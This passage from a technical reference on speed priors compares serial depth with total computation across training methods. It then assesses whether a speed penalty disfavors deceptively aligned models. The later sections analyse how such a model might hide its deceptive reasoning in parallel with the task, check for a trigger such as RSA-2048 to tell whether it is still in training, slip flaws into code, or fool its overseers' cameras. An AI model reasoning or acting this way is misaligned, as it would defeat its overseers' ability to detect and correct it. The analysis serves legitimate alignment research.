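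Recent "looped" language models, which run the same layers several times for each token, use the same idea. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) trained a model called Ouro with a uniform prior, which favors no stopping time over another, so that stopping would depend on the difficulty of the input and not on a general preference for less computation. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) kept the geometric prior and varied its strength. Moderate pressure towards early loops gave useful early answers, but too much made the model worse.

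The prior's effect also depends on how a developer applies it. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) found that applying it to every token made the model stop at similar depths regardless of difficulty. Applying it to the average over a batch lets hard tokens take longer if easy ones stop sooner. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that PonderNet's method, applied to binary addition, often collapsed to an almost fixed stopping point.

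A model may not need a learned stopping rule to save steps. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), Ouro's learned rule scored best at every budget on a general knowledge test, but stopping when the internal state was barely changing scored within one or two points of it.

### Early exit

A standard transformer can also stop partway through its layers, if developers train it to give an answer from each of them. The loss then becomes a weighted sum of the errors at every layer:

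loss = Σ over layers *l* of *w*ₗ × (error of the answer read from layer *l*).

With this kind of training, a network that has its answer ready in layer 3 no longer has the same loss as one that needs all 12 layers. *BitSkip* (2025) gives the layers weights proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If each network is wrong until its answer is ready, the first is wrong in two layers, which have 48% of the weight, and the second is wrong in eleven, which have 97%, so the second has about twice the loss.

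*Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) describes two other common choices, equal weights and weights that increase with depth. Both also reward an early answer, but increasing weights put much less pressure on the first few layers.

At a fixed width, each skipped layer reduces serial depth by one layer and total computation by one layer's worth of operations, so early exit reduces both in proportion. As with the ponder cost, a layer counts the same however much of its width the algorithm uses.

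Using fewer layers for each token does not always save time on the whole answer. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* reports that the T5-large model scored close to zero when it used only its first few layers. With early exit, it also wrote abnormally long sentences, which took more time than running the full model.

### Length penalties on reasoning

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and many of them also penalize long ones. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested a simple version on a Llama model with one billion parameters:

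reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.005 × (number of tokens).

After 50 training steps, the average answer to a set of school maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, while accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The penalty was too high for the task. By these figures, the average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because shortening the answers raised it by more than the drop in accuracy lowered it.

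Gentler penalties on length preserve more accuracy. *ExpThink* (2026) reduced the reward for correct answers that were too long. When that reward was zero, the same as for a wrong answer, the model learned to give very short, mostly wrong answers, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell to 7.9%. When it was half the normal reward, accuracy was 28.8%, and the model used an average of 5,350 tokens per problem.

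*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that penalizing the length of the whole answer shortened reasoning by more than 56% on average. A flat penalty on every step badly reduced accuracy on AIME, probably because it discouraged the long reasoning that hard problems need. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu and colleagues suggest a related explanation for such failures. Language models seem to learn both shallow heuristics and slower, more general algorithms, and fall back on the heuristics when the budget is too small.

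Penalizing the length of a single stream of text penalizes both total computation and serial depth, because each token takes one forward pass and each pass has to wait for the previous token. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) work this out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, using the same definitions of the two quantities as this reference. For an answer of *T* tokens, the serial depth is that of *T* forward passes and the total computation is the sum of the operations in those passes, so halving the answer's length roughly halves both.

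The prompt is an exception, because the model can process all of it in parallel. If the model is given a document of 10,000 tokens and writes 100, it processes about 10,100 tokens but makes only 100 forward passes in a row. Answer length is therefore a good measure of serial depth but can greatly understate total computation.

### Several answers at once

Serial depth and total computation diverge as soon as a model writes more than one answer. The table applies the analysis by Besta and colleagues to 1,000-token answers, ignoring the prompt.

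| Arrangement | Forward passes in a row | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Eight answers in parallel | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Eight answers one after another | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Reading a finished answer to score it | 1 | 1,000 |

A penalty on the combined length of the eight answers would discourage total computation, while a penalty on the longest one would discourage serial depth. Generating the answers in parallel also takes more memory, because the model has to store intermediate results for all eight at once.

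The same rule applies to the other models used in reinforcement learning, which score the answers or keep the trained model close to its starting point. If these models run in parallel on separate hardware, this stage is as deep as the deepest model. If they take turns on shared hardware, their depths add up. The total computation is the same either way.

Changing the training method can also reduce total computation and serial depth by different amounts. GRPO drops one of the models that an older method, PPO, has to run and train. This reduces total computation, but the model being trained still has to generate long answers one token at a time. Another method, DPO, trains on finished answers, so its training loop doesn't include this generation step.

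### Critical steps in Kimi K2.5

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, is a clear case of training that limits serial depth and not total computation. A coordinator divides a task among helpers, which are fixed copies of a model, and they work in parallel. In its announcement of the model, Kimi explains that the training counts "critical steps" instead of total steps:

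critical steps = Σ over stages *t* of (*S*_main(*t*) + max over *i* of *S*_sub,*i*(*t*)).

*S*_main(*t*) is the number of steps the coordinator takes in stage *t*, and *S*_sub,*i*(*t*) is the number taken by helper *i*. Only the slowest helper in each stage counts.

Suppose the coordinator takes one step to start three helpers, which need 4, 6 and 10 steps, and then one step to combine their results. The number of critical steps is 1 + 10 + 1 = 12, while the total is 1 + 20 + 1 = 22. Two changes to the plan show what the measure rewards:

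| Steps taken by the three helpers | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 and 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 8, 8 and 8 (better balanced, but with some repeated work) | 10 | 26 |
| 10, 10 and 10 (the two faster helpers do unnecessary work) | 12 | 32 |

The balanced plan scores better on critical steps even though it does more work. The last plan scores no worse than the original, because work a helper does before the slowest one finishes doesn't add to the count. The count is only a rough guide to serial depth in the strict sense, since one step of an agent can be a short command or a long passage of reasoning.

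Kimi describes critical steps as a bottleneck that makes it impractical to work through a task in sequence. They therefore act as a limit, and the reward has no term that subtracts them. It consists of

λ₁ × *r*_parallel + λ₂ × *r*_finish + *r*_perf,

where *r*_perf is success at the task, *r*_parallel rewards starting helpers and *r*_finish rewards subtasks that helpers complete. The *r*_parallel term counteracts "serial collapse", in which the coordinator goes back to using a single agent although it could use many. The *r*_finish term discourages it from starting helpers merely to collect the reward. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out, both terms shrink to zero over the course of training. It adds that Kimi has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the method.

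Serial collapse suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably favour low serial depth by itself, at least when dividing up the work is hard to learn. With the added rewards and the limit on critical steps, the number of agents running in parallel rose steadily during training. Kimi reports that, on broad searches, the trained system needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent to reach the same performance, and took up to 4.5 times less time. The announcement gives no comparable figure for total steps. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports the same range for the later K2.6, although the maximum number of helpers had risen from 100 to 300.

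More parallel work does not necessarily shorten the chain. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many helpers different models ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models reduce total computation and leave serial depth almost unchanged. They divide the feedforward part of a layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of these for each token. Kimi K2.5, for example, has 384 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so only about 32 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters are active at a time. A token therefore takes about 3% of the multiplications it would take if every parameter were active. The token still has to pass through all the layers in order, and the router adds a little depth to each.

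The developers choose the number of active experts in advance, and training doesn't reward the model for needing fewer. The design therefore limits total computation per token without favouring one learned algorithm over another. A speed prior that penalizes total computation would still give this model more weight than one of the same size that used all its experts, while a prior that penalizes serial depth would give the two nearly equal weight.

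### Waiting time and running costs

Commercial pressure acts on both serial depth and total computation, because users notice how long they wait and operators pay for processors and electricity. When a model writes eight answers in parallel, the user waits no longer than for one, but the operator pays for eight. By Brent's formula, waiting time depends more on serial depth as the number of processors grows. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* similarly argues that newer chips run more operations in parallel but no longer run each one much faster.

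Prices per token pass some of the operator's costs on to users. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5* lists the model at $0.60 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, so part of the fivefold difference probably exists because a model has to write its tokens in sequence.

The article also reports that K2.5 wrote 89 million tokens in one evaluation, compared with a median of 14 million for similar models. At $3.00 per million tokens, that is $267 instead of $42. The difference shows why operators and paying users care about total computation as well as speed, but it isn't evidence that training on critical steps made the model wordy.

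A company that sells a chat assistant therefore has more reason to reduce serial depth than one that processes documents overnight. Neither company has a reason to ignore serial depth or total computation completely, and a length penalty suits them both because it reduces both quantities.

### The 2022 proposals for a speed prior

In 2022, two posts about AI safety proposed using such methods to build a speed prior into training. Colognese's *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* suggests starting with a small network and training a slightly larger one whenever the last doesn't perform well enough. This limits total computation, but it limits serial depth only if the larger networks have more layers. Colognese considers the method impractical because every increase in size means training again.

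Both posts propose keeping the network small and running it several times on each task, with each run reading the previous run's output. Training starts with a few runs and adds more until performance is good enough. Every extra run increases serial depth and total computation by the same proportion, as with the ponder cost.

The increases are coarse, though. If a task needs 25 layers and the network has 10, the network must run three times, leaving five layers unused. A smaller network would reduce this excess, but it might be unable to learn the task however many times it runs. Colognese also suggests training a second model to predict how many runs each task needs, or penalizing the average number of runs. Either change would create pressure to reduce average computation instead of limiting the maximum.

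Early exit allows much smaller increases, because the network can stop after any layer. The designer has to decide how heavily to penalize later answers, and Colognese suggests starting with a strong penalty and reducing it until performance is satisfactory. A program could defeat this by holding back part of the solution to get more layers. Graves's networks had already learned to lower their measured cost while continuing to compute, without any plan to deceive.

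| Proposal | What the method limits or penalizes | Cost it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Wider networks | Neurons per layer | Total computation |
| Deeper networks | Layers | Both |
| More runs per task | Complete runs of the network | Both, in large jumps |
| Early exit | Layers before the answer | Both, one layer at a time |
| Direct measurement | Operations the learned program uses | Either, depending on what developers measure |

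Colognese suggests measuring computation directly in the future, when better interpretability tools might show how much a learned program uses. Limits on runs and layers penalize all the work inside a run or layer equally, whether or not the program needs it. Direct measurement could make it possible to penalize extra work that runs in parallel with the main task.

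## Which cost does the argument against deceptive reasoning need?

The argument works most directly if training penalizes total computation. It can also work if training penalizes serial depth, but only if the deceptive reasoning delays the task. Most statements of the argument leave out this condition because they don't distinguish the two costs.

The argument compares a deceptively aligned model with an honest one, which has the intended goal or something close to it and performs equally well in training. There are three premises:

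1. The deceptive model does everything the honest model does, plus some deceptive reasoning.
2. Training penalizes some cost, and the deceptive reasoning adds to that cost.
3. Nothing else that training favours outweighs the penalty.

If all three are true, training should usually produce the honest model.

### Where the first premise comes from

Christiano's version in *Open question* is about daemons, predictors with goals of their own. He imagines a daemon that does complex reasoning to decide whether it should predict well. Since the answer in training is always yes, a circuit could "skip straight to the answer". That circuit would be smaller and couldn't decide against predicting well. He also gives a second version of this intuition, that a daemon has to do the actual predicting somewhere, so it already contains a smaller circuit that predicts. In both versions, the cost is the number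 of gates, which is total computation.

Proving this is harder, because a daemon's parts could be so tangled, or even encrypted, that no efficient procedure could separate the part that predicts from the rest. Christiano points out that this rules out the most natural kind of proof, which would start from any daemon and construct a smaller circuit. The smaller circuit may still exist, though.

Hubinger writes about time instead of gates. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, he describes planning how to deceive as "one step removed" from planning how to do the task. A deceptive model and a non-deceptive one both have to work out how to do the task, but the deceptive one also has to deduce that it should. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives the example of a model that wants gold coins. Before it can do well in training, it has to reason that pursuing the training goal for now will get it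 the most coins in the long run. Hubinger calls this "a couple of extra steps" and the model "in some sense slower". The model works this out each time it runs, so the reasoning takes computation even if it doesn't make the program longer.

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* compares the two models to employees who do the same work. One just does what the boss asks, while the other also thinks about how the work might impress the boss's boss and eventually lead to the boss's job.

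"One step removed" suggests a longer chain, but the employee could scheme and work at the same time, and Christiano's smaller circuit need not be shallower. All of these intuitions support the first premise, but not the same version of the second.

In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, Colognese makes the first premise almost true by definition, because he defines misbehaviour to exclude anything that contributes to good performance. He then hopes that every misbehaving program has an honest twin, which does the same useful work and does nothing whenever the other misbehaves. The twin always does less total computation but doesn't necessarily have less serial depth, because leaving some neurons idle doesn't shorten a chain that runs through other neurons.

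### Three model programs

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares an honest program with two deceptive ones, writing each in simplified code. All three search for the action that best serves some objective, but they differ in how they arrive at that objective.

The honest program looks up a stored objective that fits what training rewards, then starts searching. The slow deceptive program starts with the simplest possible goal, which is unrelated to the task. It then has to infer that it must get out of training to achieve this goal, and that it must do well in training to get out. It also has to work out what training rewards.

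The fast deceptive program stores both objectives and checks which to use. In the post's example, it checks whether anyone has found the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. If it finds that no one has, it assumes that it is still in training and uses the same stored objective as the honest program.

| Program | What it does before it searches for an action | Description, compared with the honest program | Running time, compared with the honest program |
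|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Looks up an objective that fits training | – | – |
| Slow deceptive | Reasons from its own goal to doing well in training, then works out what training rewards | Shorter | Longer |
| Fast deceptive | Checks whether it is still in training, then looks up an objective | Slightly longer | Slightly longer |

The fast deceptive program is slightly slower and slightly more complex than the honest one. The author concludes that a preference for speed and simplicity would not produce the fast deceptive program, although training still could in some other way. The slow deceptive program is a more serious competitor because it is simpler.

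The post measures running time in steps of a Turing machine, and lists circuit depth as a separate kind of prior. On that machine, both deceptive programs have more serial depth and more total computation than the honest one. On parallel hardware, they still do more total computation, but whether they have more depth depends on whether the lines of code have to run in the order written.

Some readers doubted the first premise. One argued in the comments that a competent program works out what its environment rewards as part of doing the task, so a deceptive program would spend almost no extra time on it. The author replied that an honest program could then benefit in the same way, and that a deceptive one would still have to think about the world outside training, which might take only a little extra time but would always take some. The reader eventually agreed that a deceptive program has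 to be either slower or more complex.

Another reader questioned whether a trained network would have general planning machinery that could work with different goals. If a model's goals are bound up with its skills, removing the deceptive reasoning might not leave a working honest model. Carlsmith suggests that this link between goals and skills could put deceptive models at a disadvantage. He compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other because he will get paid at the end. The first seems likely to be better at it, since his tastes and habits all concern bricks. Carlsmith calls the idea speculative and gives it little weight.

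Even if the argument is right, it only applies to models that hide a different goal. The same reader mentioned an agent trained to guard diamonds, which learns that its overseers judge it through cameras and so fools the cameras whenever it can. The author agreed that the argument doesn't cover this agent. Fooling the cameras earns it a reward, so an honest twin that didn't fool them would do worse in training.

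### A worked example

Suppose a task takes 1,000 operations and has a serial depth of 60, so it averages about 17 operations per step. The deceptive reasoning takes 20 operations and has a depth of 12, so it averages fewer than two. One might expect a chain of inferences to be this narrow when each depends on the last.

| Arrangement | Serial depth | Total computation |
|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 60 | 1,000 |
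| Deceptive reasoning first, then the task | 72 (20% more) | 1,020 (2% more) |
| Deceptive reasoning beside the task | 60 (about the same) | 1,020 (2% more) |

Deceptive reasoning adds 2% to total computation whether it runs before the task or in parallel with it. It adds 20% to serial depth if it runs before the task, which makes depth the more sensitive measure in that case, but almost nothing if it runs in parallel.

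The reasoning also has to affect the answer. If this takes one extra step at the end, the depth rises from 60 to 61, an increase of 1.7%. In a transformer even that step might be unnecessary, because every layer already adds its output to a running sum.

With different figures, total computation could be the more sensitive measure. A model might check for many possible traps in parallel. If these checks took 600 operations at the same depth of 12, they would raise total computation by 60% and depth by at most 20%.

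Training can reduce a depth penalty on the model that reasons first by either removing the deceptive reasoning or moving it off the longest chain. Both changes bring the depth back to about 60, so the penalty does little to favor the honest model over one that reasons in parallel with the task. If the penalty is on total computation, training can eliminate the penalty for deceptive reasoning only by removing that reasoning.

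*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* conjectures that, for tasks that do not require deception, a program won't be deceptive if it is minimal by any one of four measures, including circuit depth. Depth is a problem for this conjecture because many circuits can tie for the lowest depth, and some of them may contain gates that do nothing for the task. The smallest circuit has no such gates. The survey also describes deceptive thinking as running "in conjunction with task execution", and a strict speed prior as eliminating it. If "in conjunction" means at the same time, a prior that penalizes depth would not eliminate deceptive thinking.

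Colognese raises the same problem when he warns that a penalty on serial computation could miss parallel processes devoted to deception. He doesn't revise his main argument, which the distinction doesn't affect as long as "computation" means total computation.

### Does the deceptive reasoning have to come first?

If the speed prior penalizes serial depth, the argument needs a fourth premise, that the deceptive reasoning lies on the longest chain of sequential steps. Whether this premise is true depends on what the model uses the reasoning for.

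If the deceptive reasoning supplies the goal for the task, it has to come before any step that depends on the goal. The slow deceptive program seems to work this way, because it can't choose an action until it has worked out its goal. But many steps may not depend on the goal. A model that writes code has to read the request and understand the existing program whatever its goal is, and it can do its deceptive reasoning at the same time.

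Suppose the task first needs the goal after *g* steps, the deceptive reasoning can start after *s* steps and takes *r* steps, and the longest chain runs through the point where the goal comes in. The extra depth is then

max(0, *s* + *r* − *g*).

With *r* = 12 and both *s* and *g* at zero, the extra depth is 12, as in the table. If the task doesn't need the goal until step 30 and the reasoning can start immediately, the extra depth is zero. If the model has to read for 10 steps before it can tell what situation it is in, and needs the goal at step 15, the extra depth is 7. So the reasoning adds depth only if it supplies the goal later than the task needs it.

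An author's comment on *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* illustrates how this could work with a chatbot that is rewarded in training for good customer service. An honest version wants to do whatever people seem to want, sees that customers like politeness, and is polite. A deceptive version wants to make paperclips. It notices that it can't make many now but might be able to later, concludes that it has to do well in its current job, and works out that this means doing what its overseers want. It sees that customers like politeness only after these steps.

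This is described as a sequence, but the last observation doesn't depend on the others. The chatbot can notice what customers like while it is thinking about paperclips, and combine the two conclusions at the end. It does more computation than the honest version, but some of the additional steps take no more time.

The deceptive reasoning doesn't have to come before the task if the model uses it only to decide whether to release an answer. The model can do the task as an honest model would, check in parallel whether it is still in training, and use the result at the end. During training, the check always leads the model to release the answer unchanged.

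The model needs an alternative for when the check gives the other result. Refusing to answer takes almost no preparation, but a full plan of its own could take a lot. Suppose 400 of the task's 1,000 operations are useful for any goal and the other 600 depend on the goal. A circuit that always prepares both answers does 400 + 600 + 600 + 20 = 1,620 operations, or 62% more than the honest one, at nearly the same depth. A program that can branch avoids most of the extra operations by preparing the alternative only when it needs it. It never needs the alternative in training, so training never penalizes the computation that prepares it.

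Deceptive reasoning that runs in parallel with the task adds depth only when it is deeper than the task. If an easy input needs a depth of only 8, the deceptive reasoning becomes the longest chain and raises the depth by 50%, to 12. A prior based on average depth would therefore penalize parallel deceptive reasoning on easy inputs, while one based on maximum depth would not. In the discussion after *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger predicts a similar pattern for average speed in general. He expects that a model might not be deceptive on easy inputs, where deception would waste computation, but might still be deceptive on inputs that require complex reasoning.

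Carlsmith's three kinds of deceptive reasoning differ in what has to wait for them:

| Kind of reasoning | What has to wait for it | Does a penalty on serial depth apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to do well in training | Steps that depend on the current goal | Yes, unless it finishes before the task needs the goal |
| Checking whether it is time to stop behaving well | The choice of what to output | Mostly not, if the task is deeper than the check |
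| Doing damage in the meantime and hiding it | Parts of the work itself | Usually |

To slip a flaw into a program, a deceptive model must first work out what the program looks like, and it has to think of the flaw before it can check whether anyone will notice it. This reasoning is hard to do in parallel with the task. Carlsmith expects it to be the most demanding kind of deceptive reasoning, and compares it to sabotaging the Manhattan Project rather than just spying on it. But a deceptive model can skip it and act exactly like an honest one until a good opportunity comes along.

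Of the two remaining kinds of reasoning, Carlsmith thinks deciding to do well in training is plausibly easy, but checking for an opportunity seems harder when people are monitoring the model and setting traps. He compares it to deciding whether to attempt a coup in a surveillance state where the police keep trying to trick you into one. A penalty on serial depth is therefore most likely to miss the reasoning he expects to take more computation.

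If a model writes out its deceptive reasoning in a single stream of text, each token of that reasoning delays the next token, so the fourth premise is automatically true. The premise can fail again if the model does its deceptive reasoning inside the forward passes while it writes about the task. Commenting on a later experiment, Carlsmith notes initial evidence that such reasoning may sometimes happen within forward passes, and considers this important if true.

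### How heavy would the penalty be?

The third premise is about the size of the cost, and Carlsmith is one of the few to estimate it numerically. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that takes fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. Deciding to do well in training takes at least ten of these steps, and the network starts on the task only after deciding. The decision then uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into the task.

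He compares this with the parameters a deceptive model might save by having a simpler goal. He assumes that pointing to a concept such as honesty takes at most a million parameters, which is 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter network. Saving 0.0001% of the parameters would have to outweigh losing 0.1% of the computation, which he thinks is unlikely without some further argument.

Carlsmith calls the 0.1% a share of compute, but he calculates it from serial steps. The two shares are equal only if the decision uses the full width of the network for ten steps. If it uses a hundredth of the width while the rest of the network works on the task, it takes 0.001% of the total computation and may add nothing to the depth. Carlsmith rules this out by assuming that the task has to wait for the decision. He acknowledges that the estimate may not apply to models that can do some of the reasoning in parallel,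 or to models with a memory that lets them avoid making the decision again each time.

The comparison also needs an exchange rate between computation and parameters, and the formal speed priors give a very different one. Under Levin complexity, taking 0.1% longer adds log₂ 1.001, or about 0.0014 bits, to a program's penalty. In the worked example, 20% more depth adds only 0.26 bits, and 2% more total computation adds only 0.03 bits. In all three cases, a deceptive program would score better than the honest one if it were a single bit shorter.

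In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger asks how many bits of extra selection it would take to make training favour a non-deceptive model. He thinks ten might be manageable, but 10,000 would probably mean redesigning training. For Levin complexity to provide even ten bits, the deceptive program would have to take 1,024 times as long to run as the honest one.

A speed penalty on neural networks doesn't have to follow Levin's formula. Developers can make a penalty proportional to time, like PonderNet's, as heavy as they choose. Christiano's question is about the extreme case, the smallest circuit, where saving one gate is enough to determine which circuit is selected. The argument against deceptive reasoning is convincing when total computation is strictly minimized, but much less convincing when there is only a mild preference for less of it.

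*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* treats the exchange rate as something to measure. The honest program stores a fact that the slow deceptive program has to work out every time. The author guesses that the prior usually penalizes storing the fact less than working it out, because a search has to go through several wrong candidates to find the right one. As evidence, the post mentions chess programs, which need an exponential increase in computing power to make up for a few years of improvements in heuristics. The author calls this guess a vague intuition, and thinks researchers could test it on models not far from those of 2022.

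Hubinger is more pessimistic. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, he objects that once a prior includes simplicity, it is hard to know whether the honest model saves enough time to justify its longer description. In his talk, he describes speed as traditionally more of a hard cap than a soft preference, since a network's size limits how long it can run. He expects the cap to loosen as developers build larger models, which can run simpler but slower algorithms.

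Costs this small may also have no noticeable effect on training. Carlsmith thinks speed matters more than simplicity here, but that choices such as when to stop training could easily matter much more than either. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) applies his estimate to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. The post's guess is that speed costs don't matter for such models. It proposes an experiment in which a model initially begins each chain of thought with a short deceptive passage, and gives a 75% probability that a similar amount of training would not remove the passage, even with a mild penalty on length. This would be a favourable case for the argument, because the passage adds to both serial depth and total computation and comes before the task.

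### What the findings about shortcuts imply

Parallel shortcuts seem relevant to deception because they look like evidence that training favours fast solutions. A reader of *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* similarly cited several lines of research which suggest that gradient descent already favours minimal depth. The reader proposed adjusting whatever causes this as the most direct way to control how strongly a network favours speed.

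The transformer experiments described earlier don't establish such a preference. If better experiments did, their implications for the argument would depend on how much computation the favoured solution does.

| What training favours | If the argument relies on serial depth | If it relies on total computation |
|---|---|---|
| A shallower solution that does the same work | Supports the second premise, but the fourth is still necessary | Says little |
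| A shallower solution that does more work | Supports the second premise, but the fourth is still necessary | Counts against the second premise |
| A shallower solution that does less work | May support the second premise, but doesn't show which cost matters | The same |
| A deeper solution that does less work | Counts against the second premise | Supports the second premise |

The second row describes the simple scan. If training consistently selected the scan for tracking a ball through 16 swaps of five cups, it would be selecting a method that does 15 times as much work to save 12 steps. There would be little reason to expect the same training to select against a deceptive model for doing 2% more work, particularly if the extra work added no steps.

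The fourth row is closer to Li and colleagues' result with three objects, where models learned a scan instead of a shallower method. This only weakly supports a preference for less computation, because the scan may also have been easier to learn.

Shortcuts also make the fourth premise harder to believe. The scan doesn't have to wait for the ball's position, because it prepares a result for every possible position. A deceptive model could likewise avoid waiting for its goal by preparing one answer for training and another for its own purposes while it works out which to give. The circuit that did 1,620 operations instead of 1,000 was an example of this.

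If training readily turns sequential algorithms into wide, shallow ones, there is less reason to think that deceptive reasoning would stay on the longest chain. Strong evidence that training favours low depth, even when that takes more total computation, would therefore support the second premise of the depth version but weaken the fourth. A preference for less total computation avoids this problem, because preparing two answers takes more computation than preparing one.

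## Do stored answers, lookup tables and inner search defeat the argument?

The argument assumes that a deceptive model repeats its reasoning on every run, but the model could store its conclusion and look it up. Two other objections are that a speed prior might select a table of memorized answers, or a program that searches for another program and runs it. The strength of each objection depends on whether the prior penalizes serial depth or total computation.

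### Storing the conclusion

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger concedes that the argument is much weaker for models with memory. If a deceptive model has stored what training rewards, it doesn't have to recompute this on each run, so a speed penalty applies only to looking it up.

A deceptive model can store what training rewards and the conclusion that it should pursue this for now, because neither changes during training. But it has to keep checking whether training is over. If it permanently stored the answer "not yet", it would behave well forever, like the smaller circuit that Christiano describes in *Open question*. Only a model that stores the conclusion and keeps checking is a problem for the argument.

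In the earlier example, the task takes 1,000 operations at a depth of 60, and deceptive reasoning takes 20 operations at a depth of 12. Suppose deciding to do well in training takes 14 of those 20 operations and 8 of those 12 steps, and the check takes the rest. If the model stores the decision and reads it in one operation during the check, the reasoning takes only 7 operations at a depth of 4. It then adds 0.7% to total computation instead of 2%, and at most 7% to serial depth instead of 20%. It adds no serial depth if the check runs in parallel with the task.

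Storing answers saves time but makes the model's description longer. If the slow deceptive program also stores what training rewards, it is no longer simpler than the honest program. It becomes the fast deceptive program, which is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one.

### When is storing a fact cheaper than working it out?

Under Levin complexity, storing *b* bits lowers the total penalty only if it makes the whole program more than 2^*b* times faster. In the example, storing the decision lowers the time penalty by 0.02 bits if time means total computation and by 0.17 bits if it means depth, which is less than the penalty for storing one bit. A prior of this kind would therefore favour a model that repeats its reasoning on every run.

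Circuits give the opposite result, because a constant input needs no gate. A penalty on circuit size therefore always favours storing a conclusion that never changes during training, while a penalty on depth favours storing it only if the steps that compute it are on the longest chain of gates. Hubinger suggests that the brain is also biased towards storage, since it has a huge amount of readily accessible memory but performs serial steps very slowly.

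Storing facts in a neural network mainly takes width. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers to memorize between 45 and 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris is the capital of France". The smallest width that got every fact right grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts. This doesn't count the table that represents each name as a list of numbers, which grows with the number of names. Adding layers at a fixed width increased the number of facts the model could memorize, but less than proportionally.

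Earlier estimates that Basareh and colleagues cite range from 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a 20-bit fact takes about ten parameters. In a plain network, these parameters add about ten multiplications to every run, but the multiplications can all happen in parallel. Storing a fact therefore tends to save more depth than total computation.

A transformer can also need extra storage to work facts out. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) studied questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" For 1,000 people with 17 relations each, storing every relation takes about 170,000 bits, while storing the answer to every two-step question takes 17 times as much, about 2.9 million bits.

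An ordinary program could store the relations once and use them twice in a row. A transformer can't return to an earlier layer during a forward pass, so it may need a second copy of the relations in its later layers, which would bring the total to about 340,000 bits. This explanation fitted both how much the trained models could store and which unseen questions they could answer, although Johnston and colleagues failed to find the intermediate answers inside the networks. With a chain of thought, one copy seemed to be enough. Some very small models kept memorizing each two-step answer separately, even though combining relations would have given better results.

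*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a lower bound on how many bits a transformer's layers must hold to answer such questions without a chain of thought. The layers need more bits when the token embeddings hold fewer bits.

These results suggest that the slow deceptive program would save less description length in a transformer than as code. It has to use its knowledge of training early in the forward pass to work out what to do, and may need a second copy of some of that knowledge to do the task.

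### Lookup tables

Hubinger argues in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a strong enough penalty on circuit depth or Turing machine time would select a lookup table that memorizes everything. Such a table does no deceptive reasoning, but it is useless for inputs it doesn't contain. Developers would have to add a preference for simplicity to get a model that generalizes, and this could bring back the advantage of simple deceptive goals.

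A table over three input bits has eight entries. One bit selects an entry from each of four pairs, another selects from each of the two pairs that remain, and the last selects the answer. This takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 selections at a depth of 3. A table over *n* bits takes 2^*n* − 1 selections at a depth of *n*. Each selection is a small circuit of about three gates, so the table's depth is of order *n* and its size is of order 2^*n*. A table over 20 bits takes 1,048,575 selections at a depth of only 20.

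A commenter on Hubinger's post gives the depth of a lookup table as log *n* instead of *n*. The two figures agree because the commenter's *n* is the number of entries, not the number of input bits. A table with 20 input bits has 1,048,576 entries, and log₂ 1,048,576 is 20.

The commenter argues that a table can be deeper than the function it memorizes. A circuit that outputs the last bit of its input needs at most one gate, however long the input is, while a table of the same function gets deeper with every extra bit. A depth penalty would favour the simple circuit. Hubinger replied that he was assuming the intended function is deeper than the table, which he considers a very mild assumption for realistic tasks.

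A lookup table that covers every possible input can be deeper than a circuit that computes the answer. A tree of gates computes the parity of 1,024 bits at a depth of 10, whereas a complete table has a depth of 1,024 selections and more entries than there are atoms in the universe. But a table that only has to fit the training data can be much shallower. Suppose there are 1,048,576 training examples of 16,384 bits each, with yes-or-no answers. A circuit can compare a new input with all the examples at once, taking about 14 steps to check whether all the bits match and at most 20 more to combine the results for the examples with the answer "yes".

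This table's total depth is about 34, so a depth penalty would favour it over any deeper algorithm. The penalty would still favour computing the parity of 16,384 bits over memorizing it, since the computation needs a depth of only 14, but it would probably favour memorization for many realistic tasks.

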